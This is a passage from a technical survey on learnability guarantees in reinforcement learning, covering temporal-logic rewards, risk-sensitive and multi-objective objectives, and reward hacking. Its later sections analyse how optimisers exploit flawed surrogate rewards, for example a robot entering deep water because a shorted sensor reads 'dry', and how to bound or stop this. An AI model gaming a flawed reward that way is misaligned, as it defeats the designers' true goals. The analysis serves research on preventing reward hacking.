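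The construction is easiest to follow when the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The designer picks a collection of loops of combined states, with one prescribed action for each state. Each loop satisfies the automaton's acceptance condition, and the robot stays in the loop as long as it takes the prescribed actions. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the robot follows a loop, and 0 forever after it deviates. The average reward for a run is therefore 1 or 0, however rarely the loop passes an accepting state. If the machine instead rewarded every step in the same region regardless of the robot's actions, a robot that has to keep returning to one of two neighbouring tiles could collect the full reward by standing on the other.

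When the possible transitions are unknown, the machine records every transition the robot has made and works out the loops from this record. A new transition can show that a supposed loop has an exit, and it gives the robot another chance if it has deviated. A robot that repeats the same actions forever will, with probability 1, eventually see every transition those actions can cause, so it can't earn rewards from a false loop forever.

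Every policy's average reward is at most its probability of satisfying the formula, and for each policy, some policy has an average reward at least as high as that probability. Le and colleagues conclude that every ε-optimal policy for the rewards is ε-optimal for the formula. This doesn't contradict the theorem about robust reductions, because that theorem concerns targets that are robust to small errors in the model, such as discounted reward. Average reward isn't robust to these errors, so the original difficulty remains after the translation.

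The general machine is also huge. With 16 tiles, three memory states and five actions, there are 3,840 conceivable transitions and therefore about 10¹¹⁵⁶ possible records. A program can store the current record in 3,840 bits, but a learner can't keep a separate entry for every possible record. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only one more memory state than the automaton.

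### Converging without a PAC guarantee

Average reward isn't PAC-learnable either, but Le and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn it in the limit. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the algorithm runs a PAC learner for discounted reward with

γ = 1 − 1/k, ε = 1/k and δ = 1/k².

The failure probabilities add up to less than 2, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. In the later stages, a policy with a lower average loses an amount of discounted reward that grows in proportion to k, while the permitted error shrinks. From some stage on, every policy is therefore exactly optimal for average reward. (The argument needs policies that don't randomize, like those R-MAX returns. A policy that enters a trap with a small enough probability at each step can be near-optimal for discounted reward at every stage, although its average reward is 0.)

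Combined with the translation, this shows that an algorithm can converge to an optimal policy for any LTL formula without any information about the transition probabilities, which answers another question that Alur and colleagues had left open. But the designer cannot tell from this result when to stop the algorithm. In the gamble example, the discounted learner aims for the wrong policy until stage 891 if p is 0.01, and until about stage 9 million if p is one in a million.

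Kazemi and colleagues avoid the sequence of discount factors by learning average reward directly, using Differential Q-learning. The agent learns in one run without resets. This requires an environment without permanent traps, in which the agent can get from every state to every other, and a formula that no finite beginning can violate. G F check and F G up qualify, but G ¬water doesn't. Even then, the automaton can create traps in the combined environment, for example after a wrong guess. Kazemi and colleagues build a reward machine that avoids this and prove that their method converges to an optimal policy. In their experiments, the method reliably converged to optimal policies in tasks without resets, including some where earlier methods failed.

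The theorem still establishes only convergence, and the absence of traps isn't enough for a PAC guarantee. For G F check, a policy that picks actions at random is already optimal, because in an environment without traps it visits every state again and again. F G up is harder, even if the cart can pick the pole up after a fall. As with G up, the learner has to distinguish a way of balancing that never drops the pole from one that very rarely does, and it can't determine in advance how many steps that will take.

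## Objectives about risk, variety or several goals

Every objective so far has assigned a number to each trajectory, and a policy's value has been the average of those numbers. A designer may instead care about the worst trajectories, how evenly a robot covers a building, or several goals at once. Such objectives can depend on the whole distribution of trajectories, so the continuity test, which is for functions of a single trajectory, doesn't apply to them directly. Algorithms can still learn many of them with a guarantee, usually because a set of ordinary averages determines their value.

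### The mean of the worst outcomes

Suppose policy A always returns 1, while policy B returns 0 with probability 0.05 and 1.2 otherwise. B has the higher mean, 1.14, but a cautious designer may still prefer A. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) expresses this preference. It is the mean of the worst fraction τ of outcomes, where τ is the risk tolerance. At τ = 0.05, A has a CVaR of 1 and B has a CVaR of 0. At τ = 0.1, B's CVaR rises to 0.6, because half of the worst 10% of its outcomes are 0 and half are 1.2. B overtakes A once τ exceeds 0.3, and at τ = 1 CVaR is the ordinary mean.

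This ranking violates the independence axiom, so no score for single runs can reproduce it. If a coin is tossed before each run and the return is set to 0 on heads, both policies have a worst-5% mean of 0, and the preference for A disappears.

Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, use a formula that almost turns CVaR back into an average:

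CVaR(X) = max over b of ( b − E[(b − X)⁺] / τ ).

Here X is the return, b is a number called the budget, and (b − X)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below the budget (or 0 if it doesn't). For A, the best budget is 1, which leaves no shortfall. For B at τ = 0.05, every budget from 0 to 1.2 scores 0.

For a fixed b, the expression in brackets is the average of one number per trajectory, so the continuity test applies. Changing the return by some amount changes this number by at most 1/τ times that amount. For discounted reward with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, a tolerance of τ = 0.05 therefore raises the horizon from 44 steps to 73. The policy also has to track how much of the budget is left, because a robot that has already collected its whole budget can't have a shortfall, whatever it does next.

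Another way to express caution is to average a concave function of the return, such as its square root. A sure return of 5 then beats an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble has the higher mean. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate prove that no scalar reward can express this objective in general. If γ is at least 0.5 and two scalar rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, their returns differ only by a positive factor and an added constant, so they also rank gambles the same way. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on what the robot has already collected, which a scalar reward doesn't take into account.

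Such a utility still gives each run a number. If it is continuous over the whole range of possible returns, it passes the continuity test and is therefore PAC-learnable. The square root passes the test, but the logarithm fails it if a return can be 0.

### How much caution costs the learner

The best CVaR results bound regret, the total shortfall from the optimal CVaR over K episodes. Wang and colleagues prove that, with returns between 0 and 1, no algorithm can guarantee regret below about √(|S||A|K/τ) in every environment. At τ = 0.05, reaching a given average shortfall therefore takes about 20 times as many episodes as it would for the mean, intuitively because only one episode in 20 is among the worst 5%.

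Their algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, achieves this rate if every policy's return has a probability density above some minimum. That assumption excludes policy B and any grid on which the return can take only finitely many values. Without it, the bound they prove is larger by a factor of 1/√τ. The earlier *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers a broad class of risk measures, but its bound for CVaR is larger by a further factor of |S|√H, or about 62 for 16 tiles and 15 steps.

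Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, removes the density assumption without changing the algorithm. The algorithm can always choose a budget of 0, which scores 0, so the budget it chooses must have an estimated score of at least 0. The estimated average shortfall is therefore at most τ. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance is no larger than its mean, so it varies little and is easier to estimate.

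The improvement is in the part of the bound that dominates for large K. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that part starts to dominate only after about 130 billion episodes on a grid with 16 tiles, five actions and 15-step episodes, with τ = 0.05.

Wang and colleagues note that a uniform mixture of a low-regret algorithm's policies also gives a PAC guarantee. The guarantee holds if the designer draws one policy after training and keeps it, but it can fail if the robot draws a new one before every run. Suppose nine in ten of the policies always return 1 and the rest always return 0. Their average CVaR is 0.9, but a robot that redraws before each run gets 0 on a tenth of its runs, so the mean of its worst 5% of runs is 0. For large state spaces, *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) bounds the number of samples in terms of the dimension of a learned representation.

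A stricter objective, iterated CVaR, applies the same caution to the future at every step, not once to the total. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) gives a lower bound of

(1 − γτ)|S||A| / (τ(1 − γ)⁴ε²)

samples and an upper bound that nearly matches it when ε is small. For the 16-tile grid with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, the formula gives 1.5 billion, compared with 8 million for the mean.

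### Covering a building in one run or on average

Suppose an inspection robot should spread its time evenly over a building. One measure of evenness is the entropy of its visit frequencies, which is highest when they are all equal. Unlike expected reward, entropy is a nonlinear function of these frequencies. Researchers call problems with such objectives convex or general-utility reinforcement learning.

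These objectives are learnable, sometimes from relatively few samples. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) gives an algorithm for this entropy with a sample complexity of H³|S|²|A|/ε², then uses regularization to reduce it to H²|S||A|/ε². With 16 tiles, five actions, H = 15 and ε = 0.1, the two formulas give 432 million and 1.8 million.

These results concern the entropy of frequencies averaged over infinitely many runs, which may not be what the designer wants. Suppose the building has two rooms and each run lasts ten steps. Policy C tosses a coin to choose a room and spends the whole run there. Policy D spends six steps in the left room and four in the right. Averaged over many runs, C divides its time equally and has an entropy of 1 bit, while D has 0.97. In any single run, C has an entropy of 0 and D still has 0.97, so D is much better if the robot inspects the building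 only once.

This conflict can't arise with ordinary reward, because the average of a linear function over runs equals the function of the average. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Mirco Mutti and co-authors, bounds the error from optimizing for infinitely many runs when only a few will count, and reports experiments in which the error is significant. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the problem remains even when each run is endless, contrary to what Mutti and co-authors suggested in a 2023 paper. For example, if the doors lock behind the robot, even an endless run covers only one room.

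When each run is judged separately, every trajectory has a number again, so the continuity test applies. For runs of fixed length, the objective is always PAC-learnable. Planning becomes the hard part, because the best action may depend on which rooms the robot has already visited. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) treats the problem as an "occupancy MDP" and uses tree search to choose each action. With enough search iterations, the chosen action is provably optimal, but the result doesn't bound the number of samples needed to learn the dynamics.

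### Several goals at once

With several rewards, the designer needs a rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate prove that a scalar reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes

- lexicographic priority, where a later goal only breaks ties on earlier ones;
- max-min, which judges a policy by its worst goal;
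- counting how many goals reach a threshold;
- maximizing one goal subject to a minimum for another.

They require the scalar reward to rank all policies correctly, including bad ones, because practical algorithms rarely find the optimal policy. A scalar reward that misranks some policies might still have the right optimal policy, but a policy that is nearly optimal for that reward could be poor under the designer's rule.

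Max-min is comparatively easy to learn. If the estimated value of every goal is within η of the truth, so is the estimated minimum, however many goals there are. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats each goal as a different person's interest. It finds that regret for max-min doesn't grow with the number of people, although its regret bound for Nash welfare, another fairness objective, does.

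The designer again has to choose between averages and single runs. Suppose a robot can bring one unit of supplies to either of two laboratories, or 0.4 to each. Choosing the laboratory by coin flip gives each one 0.5 on average, so the minimum of the averages is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for splitting the load. But on every run, one laboratory gets nothing, so the average of the minimum is 0 for the coin flip and 0.4 for splitting. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) maximizes expected welfare, which corresponds to the average of the minimum in this example. No weighted sum would favor splitting the load, because one of the full deliveries always scores at least 0.5.

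Strict priorities between goals are harder to learn. Suppose staying dry comes before speed, and a fast route and a slow route both keep a robot dry 90% of the time. The fast route is then better. But if the fast route actually keeps the robot dry 89.9999% of the time, the slow route is better, and no sample size fixed in advance is large enough to rule out an even smaller difference. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) report that the few earlier methods designed specifically for such tasks were heuristics without guarantees, because the tasks don't satisfy the Bellman equation, which standard algorithms use to plan backwards one step at a time.

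*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines approximate optimality with a tolerance for each goal. The definition keeps only the policies within ε₁ of the best on the first goal, then those within ε₂ of the best remaining policy on the second, and so on. If the robot may choose between policies at random before each run, small errors in the model have only small effects. For example, let ε₁ be 0.05, let the second goal's values lie between 0 and 1, and suppose every estimated value is within 0.001 of the truth. If the robot runs the safest policy 4% of the time and the best allowed policy otherwise, this mixture stays within the tolerance even when judged by the estimates. A learner that applies the definition to its estimates therefore exceeds the tolerance by at most 0.002 and loses at most 0.042 on the second goal compared with the best allowed policy.

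If the rule is a weighted sum but the designer hasn't chosen the weights, one dataset can cover all of them. Near-optimal policies for the separate goals are not enough. If three actions give the two goals (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), equal weights favour the third action, which is best for neither goal alone. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, proves that covering every weighting of m known rewards takes about

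|S||A| · min(|S|, 1 + log m) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples, and that for small ε this is the best possible rate up to logarithms. Compared with a single reward, the extra factor is about 2 for three goals and 8 for a thousand. For an agent that has to walk, *Accommodating Picky Customers* (2020) gives a bound that grows linearly in m, up to |S|.

### Goals about what the robot could do

The task "always be able to return to the start" requires only that a robot could go back, which depends on the environment's dynamics as well as on the robot's trajectory. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. In any single known environment, an ordinary reward can rank policies the same way as the task, for instance by penalizing each tile from which return is impossible. But they prove that no single reward does so in all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend on the dynamics.

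Learning whether the robot is "able to" return raises the same problem as the icy tile, because a learner can't tell a one-way door from a door that opens one time in a billion. A deadline helps here too. The designer can reward the robot's highest achievable probability of returning within, say, 20 steps.

### Exploring first and choosing the reward later

Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, separate data collection from the choice of objective. The agent explores without seeing any rewards. Afterwards, it must return an ε-optimal policy for any reward function it receives, without collecting more data. The designer of the grid robot could then try any number of water penalties on the same dataset. The algorithm has four steps:

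1. For each tile and step number, set the reward to 1 for being on that tile at that step and 0 otherwise, and use a standard algorithm to learn policies that get there. On arrival, these policies choose an action at random.
2. Follow randomly chosen policies from this collection and record the transitions.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities.
4. For each reward function, plan in the estimated model.

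The learner can ignore any tiles that are almost unreachable. With 16 tiles, H = 15 and ε = 0.1, the analysis leaves out a tile at a given step if every policy has less than a 1 in 72,000 chance of reaching it at that step. Any reward there would add too little to matter within 15 steps.

The main term of the bound is H⁵|S|²|A|/ε² episodes, or 97 billion on this grid. A lower-order term is much larger here, at about 560 trillion. Later algorithms reduced the main term to H³|S|²|A|/ε², or 432 million. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proved that this is the best possible rate, up to logarithms, when the dynamics may change from step to step. This rate is |S| times the rate for one known reward, so being able to choose any reward later multiplies the episodes needed on this grid by 16.

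Learning takes fewer episodes when the designer can list M candidate rewards before exploration begins. The algorithm in Chen and Zhang's *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs about |S||A|H³ log M/ε² episodes, or 62 million for ten rewards. It computes an optimistic and a conservative estimate for each reward, and explores more for the rewards where the two are far apart.

The other objectives in this section require a dataset that can be used to estimate the value of every policy accurately, not just to find one good policy for each reward. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) targets this directly with a variant of Fiechter's 1994 algorithm.

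| Objective | Can reward-free data serve it? |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with weights chosen later | Yes |
| Minimum of several average returns | Yes, with no loss of accuracy in the minimum |
| Lexicographic priority with a tolerance | Yes, but a small tolerance requires very accurate values |
| Exact priority, or counting goals above a threshold | Not in general, because a tiny error can change the answer |
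| Entropy of average visit frequencies | Yes, because each frequency is the value of a 0-or-1 reward, but dedicated exploration needs fewer samples |
| Reaching the flag eventually | Only within the H steps explored |

CVaR needs a separate argument because the robot's policy depends on its remaining budget as well as its tile, while the guarantee of Jin and colleagues covers rewards that depend only on the tile, the action and the step number. If the rewards are known, the robot can calculate the budget by subtraction, so the budget needs no exploration. But the estimated transition probabilities must be accurate enough for every budget at once. Chen cites work by Ni and co-authors on reward-free exploration designed for CVaR.

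## Bounding the true loss when a surrogate is optimised

PAC guarantees concern only the surrogate, so strictly speaking they still hold under reward hacking, although Yang writes that reward hacking undermines them. To conclude anything about the policy's true value, the designer needs a second inequality that relates the surrogate to the true objective.

### When the guarantee carries over

Suppose the two objectives differ by at most η on every trajectory. Their averages then differ by at most η too, so every policy's true value V is within η of its surrogate value Ṽ. If the learned policy π is ε-optimal for the surrogate, then

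V(π) ≥ Ṽ(π) − η ≥ Ṽ* − ε − η ≥ V* − ε − 2η.

The learned policy is therefore (ε + 2η)-optimal for the true objective, with the same probability and the same number of samples. (The proof that uniformly continuous objectives are learnable used this argument, with η as the error from cutting the objective at a horizon.)

No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose two policies have true values of 0.60 and 0.35 and surrogate values of 0.50 and 0.45, so η = 0.1. With ε = 0.05, the learner may return the second policy, losing 0.25 in true value, which equals ε + 2η. More data would reduce ε but not the 2η = 0.2 that comes from the surrogate.

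For discounted rewards, an error of at most 0.01 at every step adds up to a total error η of at most 0.01/(1 − γ), or 0.1 at γ = 0.9. The extra loss is then at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. But if the reward is wrong by 1 on one tile where the robot can stay forever, η is 10, the whole scale, even if the reward is correct on the other 15 tiles.

Requiring a small η on every trajectory is often stricter than necessary, because the loss depends on only two policies. It is at most ε, plus the amount by which the surrogate overestimates the learned policy, plus the amount by which it underestimates the truly best policy. For example, if the true objective is F goal and the surrogate adds a deadline of H steps, a run that arrives one step late has a true value of 1 and a surrogate value of 0, so η is 1 and the general bound is useless. However, as shown earlier, this surrogate never overestimates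 a policy, and it underestimates the best one by at most ℓ/H, where ℓ is that policy's expected conditional distance. The loss is therefore at most ε + ℓ/H, which is 0.1 for ε = 0.05, ℓ = 12 and H = 240.

The designer can measure the overestimate by running the learned policy and judging the results. The underestimate is harder to measure because nobody has the truly best policy to run.

### A surrogate that is wrong about one policy

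Suppose the robot's water sensor shorts out in deep water and reads "dry". The surrogate is the probability of reaching the flag without a "wet" reading, and the robot has three policies.

| Policy | True value | Surrogate value |
|---|---|---|
| Long dry route | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Route along the water's edge | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Through the deep pool | 0 | 0.98 |

The surrogate is exactly right about two of the three policies, but it ranks the worst policy highest. With ε = 0.1, a PAC learner may still return the long dry route, since 0.90 is within 0.1 of 0.98. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the learner chooses the pool at least 99% of the time. In this example, a stricter guarantee for the surrogate makes the bad outcome more certain.

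Agreement on more policies doesn't help. If we add 97 policies with true values between 0 and 0.9 that the surrogate scores correctly, the two objectives agree on the order of 98% of all pairs, but the surrogate still ranks the pool first.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general version of this. In their model, an agent optimises a surrogate over a finite set of outcomes that people rate from 0 to 1. The surrogate passes a test if its ratings differ from people's on no more than a set share of outcomes. The paper calls a surrogate catastrophic if the expected true value always falls to its minimum as the agent's optimising power grows. If people rate no outcome 1, and don't rate all outcomes the same, a catastrophic surrogate can pass whenever the test allows even one difference, because it only has to rate the worst outcome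 1 and can match people's ratings on the rest.

One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, where one of the four switch settings causes a crash and the surrogate is wrong only about that setting. Ten switches would have 1,024 settings, so such a surrogate would pass even a test that allows differences on 0.1% of them. If people do rate some outcomes as perfect, a catastrophic surrogate must also score all of those lower, so the test can allow more differences. The theorem shows that a bad surrogate can pass but doesn't estimate how often one would.

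### Unhackable pairs

Another approach is to look for a surrogate that never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call such a surrogate and the true reward an unhackable pair. One reward may still give two policies the same value when the other gives them different values. An unhackable pair is uninteresting if one reward gives all policies the same value or if both rewards rank all policies identically.

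They illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A surrogate that gives a reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. A surrogate that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms.

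If the robot may randomize, the first surrogate is hackable too. Cleaning only the attic has a surrogate value of 1 and a true value of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.9 has a lower surrogate value, 0.9, but a higher true value, 1.9.

The same thing happens in every finite environment. As in Abel and colleagues' linear program, a policy's value is the sum of its discounted visit counts, each multiplied by its reward. Each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. On a grid with 16 tiles and five actions, the points for all stochastic policies fill a 64-dimensional region. The proof that nearly all pairs are hackable goes as follows.

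1. Take a policy in the interior of the region. The points with the same true value as this policy form a flat slice through it, and so do the points with the same surrogate value.
2. If the two slices differ, they cross and divide the nearby policies into four parts. In one part, the true value is higher and the surrogate value is lower, so the pair is hackable.
3. An unhackable pair must therefore have the same slices. Because values are linear in visit counts, this holds throughout the region, and the rewards rank policies either identically or in exactly opposite orders. Opposite orders are hackable, which leaves only identical ones.

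The paper's abstract states that one reward in an unhackable pair must be constant, but the theorem also allows pairs that rank policies identically, such as a reward and its double. The theorem holds even within the set of ε-optimal policies, so a designer can't avoid it by considering only the policies that a PAC learner might return.

This result does not imply a large true loss, because the definition of hackability ignores the size of a reversal. A surrogate that is within 0.001 of the truth on every trajectory is almost always hackable, but it adds at most 0.002 to the learner's loss beyond ε. An unhackable surrogate can still lead to a large loss. If three policies have true values of 1, 0.01 and 0 and surrogate values of 1, 1 and 0, no pair is reversed, but the learner may return the second policy and lose 0.99. For a guarantee about true value, a small η is therefore more useful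 than unhackability.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition of unhackability arguably too strict. It covers policies that do badly on the surrogate but well on the true objective, even though training on the surrogate is unlikely to find them. Their example is that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, the surrogate's best policy and a reference policy. Unhackability then means that if the surrogate's best policy scores higher than the reference on the surrogate, it scores at least as high on the true objective.

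Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones, some reward forms an unhackable pair with the true reward without ranking the policies identically. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, avoiding rewards that make all policies equal. Every strict preference between policies must eventually reverse, and it has to pass through a tie first. At the first tie, the reward gives equal value to at least two policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it has not yet reversed any preference, so it meets both conditions.

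The original theorem requires only two policies with different visit counts, which is not enough. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. With just two policies, a surrogate can only tie them, rank them as the true reward does, or reverse that ranking. Even the corrected theorem gives the designer little practical help, because the construction starts from the true reward and needs the visit counts, which depend on the unknown dynamics.

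### Why more training can lower the true value

Surrogates often work well at first and fail later. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the pattern with the same picture of policies as points.

The region of possible visit counts has flat sides, and its corners correspond to deterministic policies. Each reward function has a direction in this space along which value rises fastest. The angle θ between the surrogate's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards disagree. When θ = 0, they rank all policies identically.

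With two states and two actions, the region is a flat polygon, which we can draw like a map. Suppose the surrogate points north and the true reward points 53° east of north, and each rises by 1 per unit of distance in its own direction. Training starts inside the polygon and moves north, so each unit of distance raises the surrogate value by 1 and the true value by 0.6. After one unit, the path reaches an edge that runs 0.6 units north for every 0.8 units west. The fastest way to raise the surrogate is now along this edge, where each unit of distance raises the surrogate value by 0.6 but lowers the true value by 0.28.

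A true reward within 90° of the surrogate therefore rises at first, and it can start to fall only when the path hits a wall. Later walls are riskier because the path turns further from the surrogate's direction at each one.

This leads to a stopping rule. If a step makes an angle φ with the surrogate, and the true reward may lie up to θ away on the other side, the step can lower the true value whenever φ + θ exceeds 90°. In terms of quantities that one can calculate, the designer should stop as soon as

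(gain in surrogate value) / (distance between visit counts) < sin θ · (length of the surrogate's reward vector).

The length counts only the part of the reward vector that can affect how policies rank. In the example, sin θ is 0.8 and the length is 1, so the threshold is 0.8. The first stretch gains 1 per unit of distance, so training continues. The wall gains 0.6, so training stops when it reaches the wall. (The published pseudocode reverses this inequality, so it would continue when it should stop.) If the gain per unit of distance never rises during training, the stopping point has the best worst-case true value of all policies along the path, given that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the surrogate and has a fixed length.

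The rule can stop optimisation while the true value is still rising. If the true reward in the example had pointed 53° west of north, it would have run parallel to the wall. Each further unit would then have added 1 to the true value, but a designer who knew only the angle would still have had to stop.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true value rises and then falls. They used grids, a cliff that the agent may slip off, trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. In each, they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward, and made ten surrogates by mixing the two in different proportions. They then used two methods to optimise each surrogate with increasing intensity. Over 30,400 data points, the true value rose and then dropped in 19.3% of cases.

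That share depends on how they generated the surrogates, and designers don't choose rewards by mixing in random ones. It also counts only drops, so it excludes surrogates that steadily improve the robot but leave it far short of the optimum. A guarantee for the true objective would fail for those too.

The stopping rule prevented the drop in every case, apart from about 1% of data points lost to numerical errors. It also reduced the true reward by averages ranging from 10% in random environments to 44% in the cliff environment. In some runs it raised the true reward, because continuing to optimise would have done more harm.

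To use the rule, a designer needs an upper limit on θ, which depends on the true reward and the dynamics. If the limit is lower than the actual θ, the rule no longer guarantees protection. If the designer knows only that θ is at most 90°, the rule stops training almost at once. By design, early stopping also replaces the PAC guarantee for the surrogate with a guarantee that training won't have reduced the true value.

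Other methods restrict the optimisation without using an angle. *Correlated Proxies*, which defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, assumes a known correlation between the surrogate and the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the method keeps the learned policy's visits close to those of the base policy and derives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The robot example shows why the visits must stay close, because a base policy that never enters the pool produces data on which the surrogate is perfect despite the faulty sensor.

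Cross and colleagues point to quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring share of options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. If it chose from the top ten of the 100 policies above, the robot would enter the pool one time in ten.

### Goals that the surrogate leaves out

Many surrogates are wrong because they omit something, rather than through an accident like the faulty sensor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), using a model where a person cares about several attributes of the world but the surrogate includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the optimiser could still move resources from it to an attribute the surrogate includes.

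Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The system starts with levels of 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and the surrogate counts only revenue and quality. As these two rise at the expense of the others, the total first climbs to 20, with all four at 5. It then falls to 14.1, with revenue and quality at about 7.1 and the other two at 0, which leaves the designer worse off than at the start.

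Under stronger conditions, the loss has no limit. Roughly, each additional unit of an attribute must matter less or require more resources than the last, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough and keep freeing resources as it falls. The paper presents the recommendation example as meeting these conditions, but it fails the last one. The square of a negative level is positive, so pushing diversity below 0 would use up attention, and the total never settles below 14.1.

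Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. If the system keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, any gain on a suitable surrogate is a true gain, but the designer must find a way to protect attributes that the surrogate doesn't list. The designer can instead keep changing the surrogate to cover the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. In the example, revenue and quality are the right choice until all four levels reach 5, and then the designer should stop or switch. This second remedy works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for the designer to keep up and doesn't waste the resources it takes.

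The model covers only surrogates that ignore some attributes completely. Cross and colleagues report Neth's 2026 criticism that surrogates that include every attribute in simplified form also deserve study, and they find conditions under which some of these are catastrophic too.

### When a formula is itself a surrogate

Yang traces reward hacking to the use of a surrogate. If the designer could state the true objective directly and the agent could learn it with a guarantee, the agent's behavior "would be predictably optimal". The inference is valid because this is the case η = 0. But in practice the designer writes a formula and connects it to labels, and either can be wrong.

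Suppose a dry tile has a bird's nest on it, which the designer didn't consider. If walking over the nest raises the probability of reaching the flag dry from 0.900 to 0.901, the best policy for F goal ∧ G ¬water walks over it. Protecting the nest is an omitted goal, just as diversity was. Because the formula's value is a probability of success, the best policy will do any amount of damage that the formula doesn't mention if doing so raises that probability even slightly.

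Labels are a second source of error. A formula refers to "water", but a camera and a classifier may decide which states count as water. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a cleaning robot that might judge an office clean because it has closed its eyes. The robot with the shorted sensor does something similar, even if its formula is correct.

Random label errors also cause problems for formulas about an unlimited future. Suppose the classifier mistakes a dry tile for water with probability 0.01, independently at each step. If a robot never touches water, its labelled run then satisfies G ¬water with probability 0.86 over 15 steps and 0.37 over 100 steps. Over an endless run the probability is 0 for every policy, so every policy is optimal and the guarantee is useless.

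When the task has a deadline of H steps, the designer can bound the extra loss that wrong labels cause. If the chance of a wrong label is at most e at each step, whatever the robot does, then a run contains a wrong label with probability at most He, so every policy's value is off by at most η = He. For H = 15 and e = 0.001, η is 0.015 and the extra loss is at most 2η = 0.03. High average accuracy does not guarantee a small e, because the bound must hold whatever the robot does. A classifier that is right on 99.9% of test images but always mistakes deep water for dry ground has an e of 1, because the robot can go into deep water and stay there.

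The best reply on Yang's behalf is that mistakes in a formula are easier to find and correct than mistakes in a penalty. A designer who watches a single run over the nest can see that the formula wrongly accepts it, without knowing how often the robot slips. No single run shows whether a water penalty should be −1 or −10, because the right value depends on the dynamics. Adding G ¬nest to the formula fixes the problem on every grid. The designer can test the labels separately, one kind of tile at a time.

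This reply works for the failures on Yang's grid, which come from turning a task into numbers. It doesn't support the broader claim that stating the objective removes reward hacking, since a formula can't protect things its author forgot or the sensors can't detect. Yang's formula for the grid also isn't PAC-learnable, so a designer who wants a guarantee without further assumptions still has to replace it with a learnable surrogate.

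If every policy's value under the formula is within η₁ of its true value to the designer, and wrong labels shift it by at most η₂, the true loss is at most ε + 2(η₁ + η₂). The designer chooses ε and can estimate η₂ by testing the classifier. Calculating η₁ would require an exact specification of what the designer wants, so the only evidence about it comes from people judging what the robot does.

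## When the reward is learned from human judgments

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to such comparisons and train a policy to score highly on it. The reward model is a surrogate, and nobody knows in advance where it is wrong. When the policy is a language model, the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action, so much of the theory concerns one-step problems.

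### From comparisons to rewards

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers a to b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Fitting means choosing the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable. The data can't determine a constant added to every reward, but this doesn't affect which policy is best.

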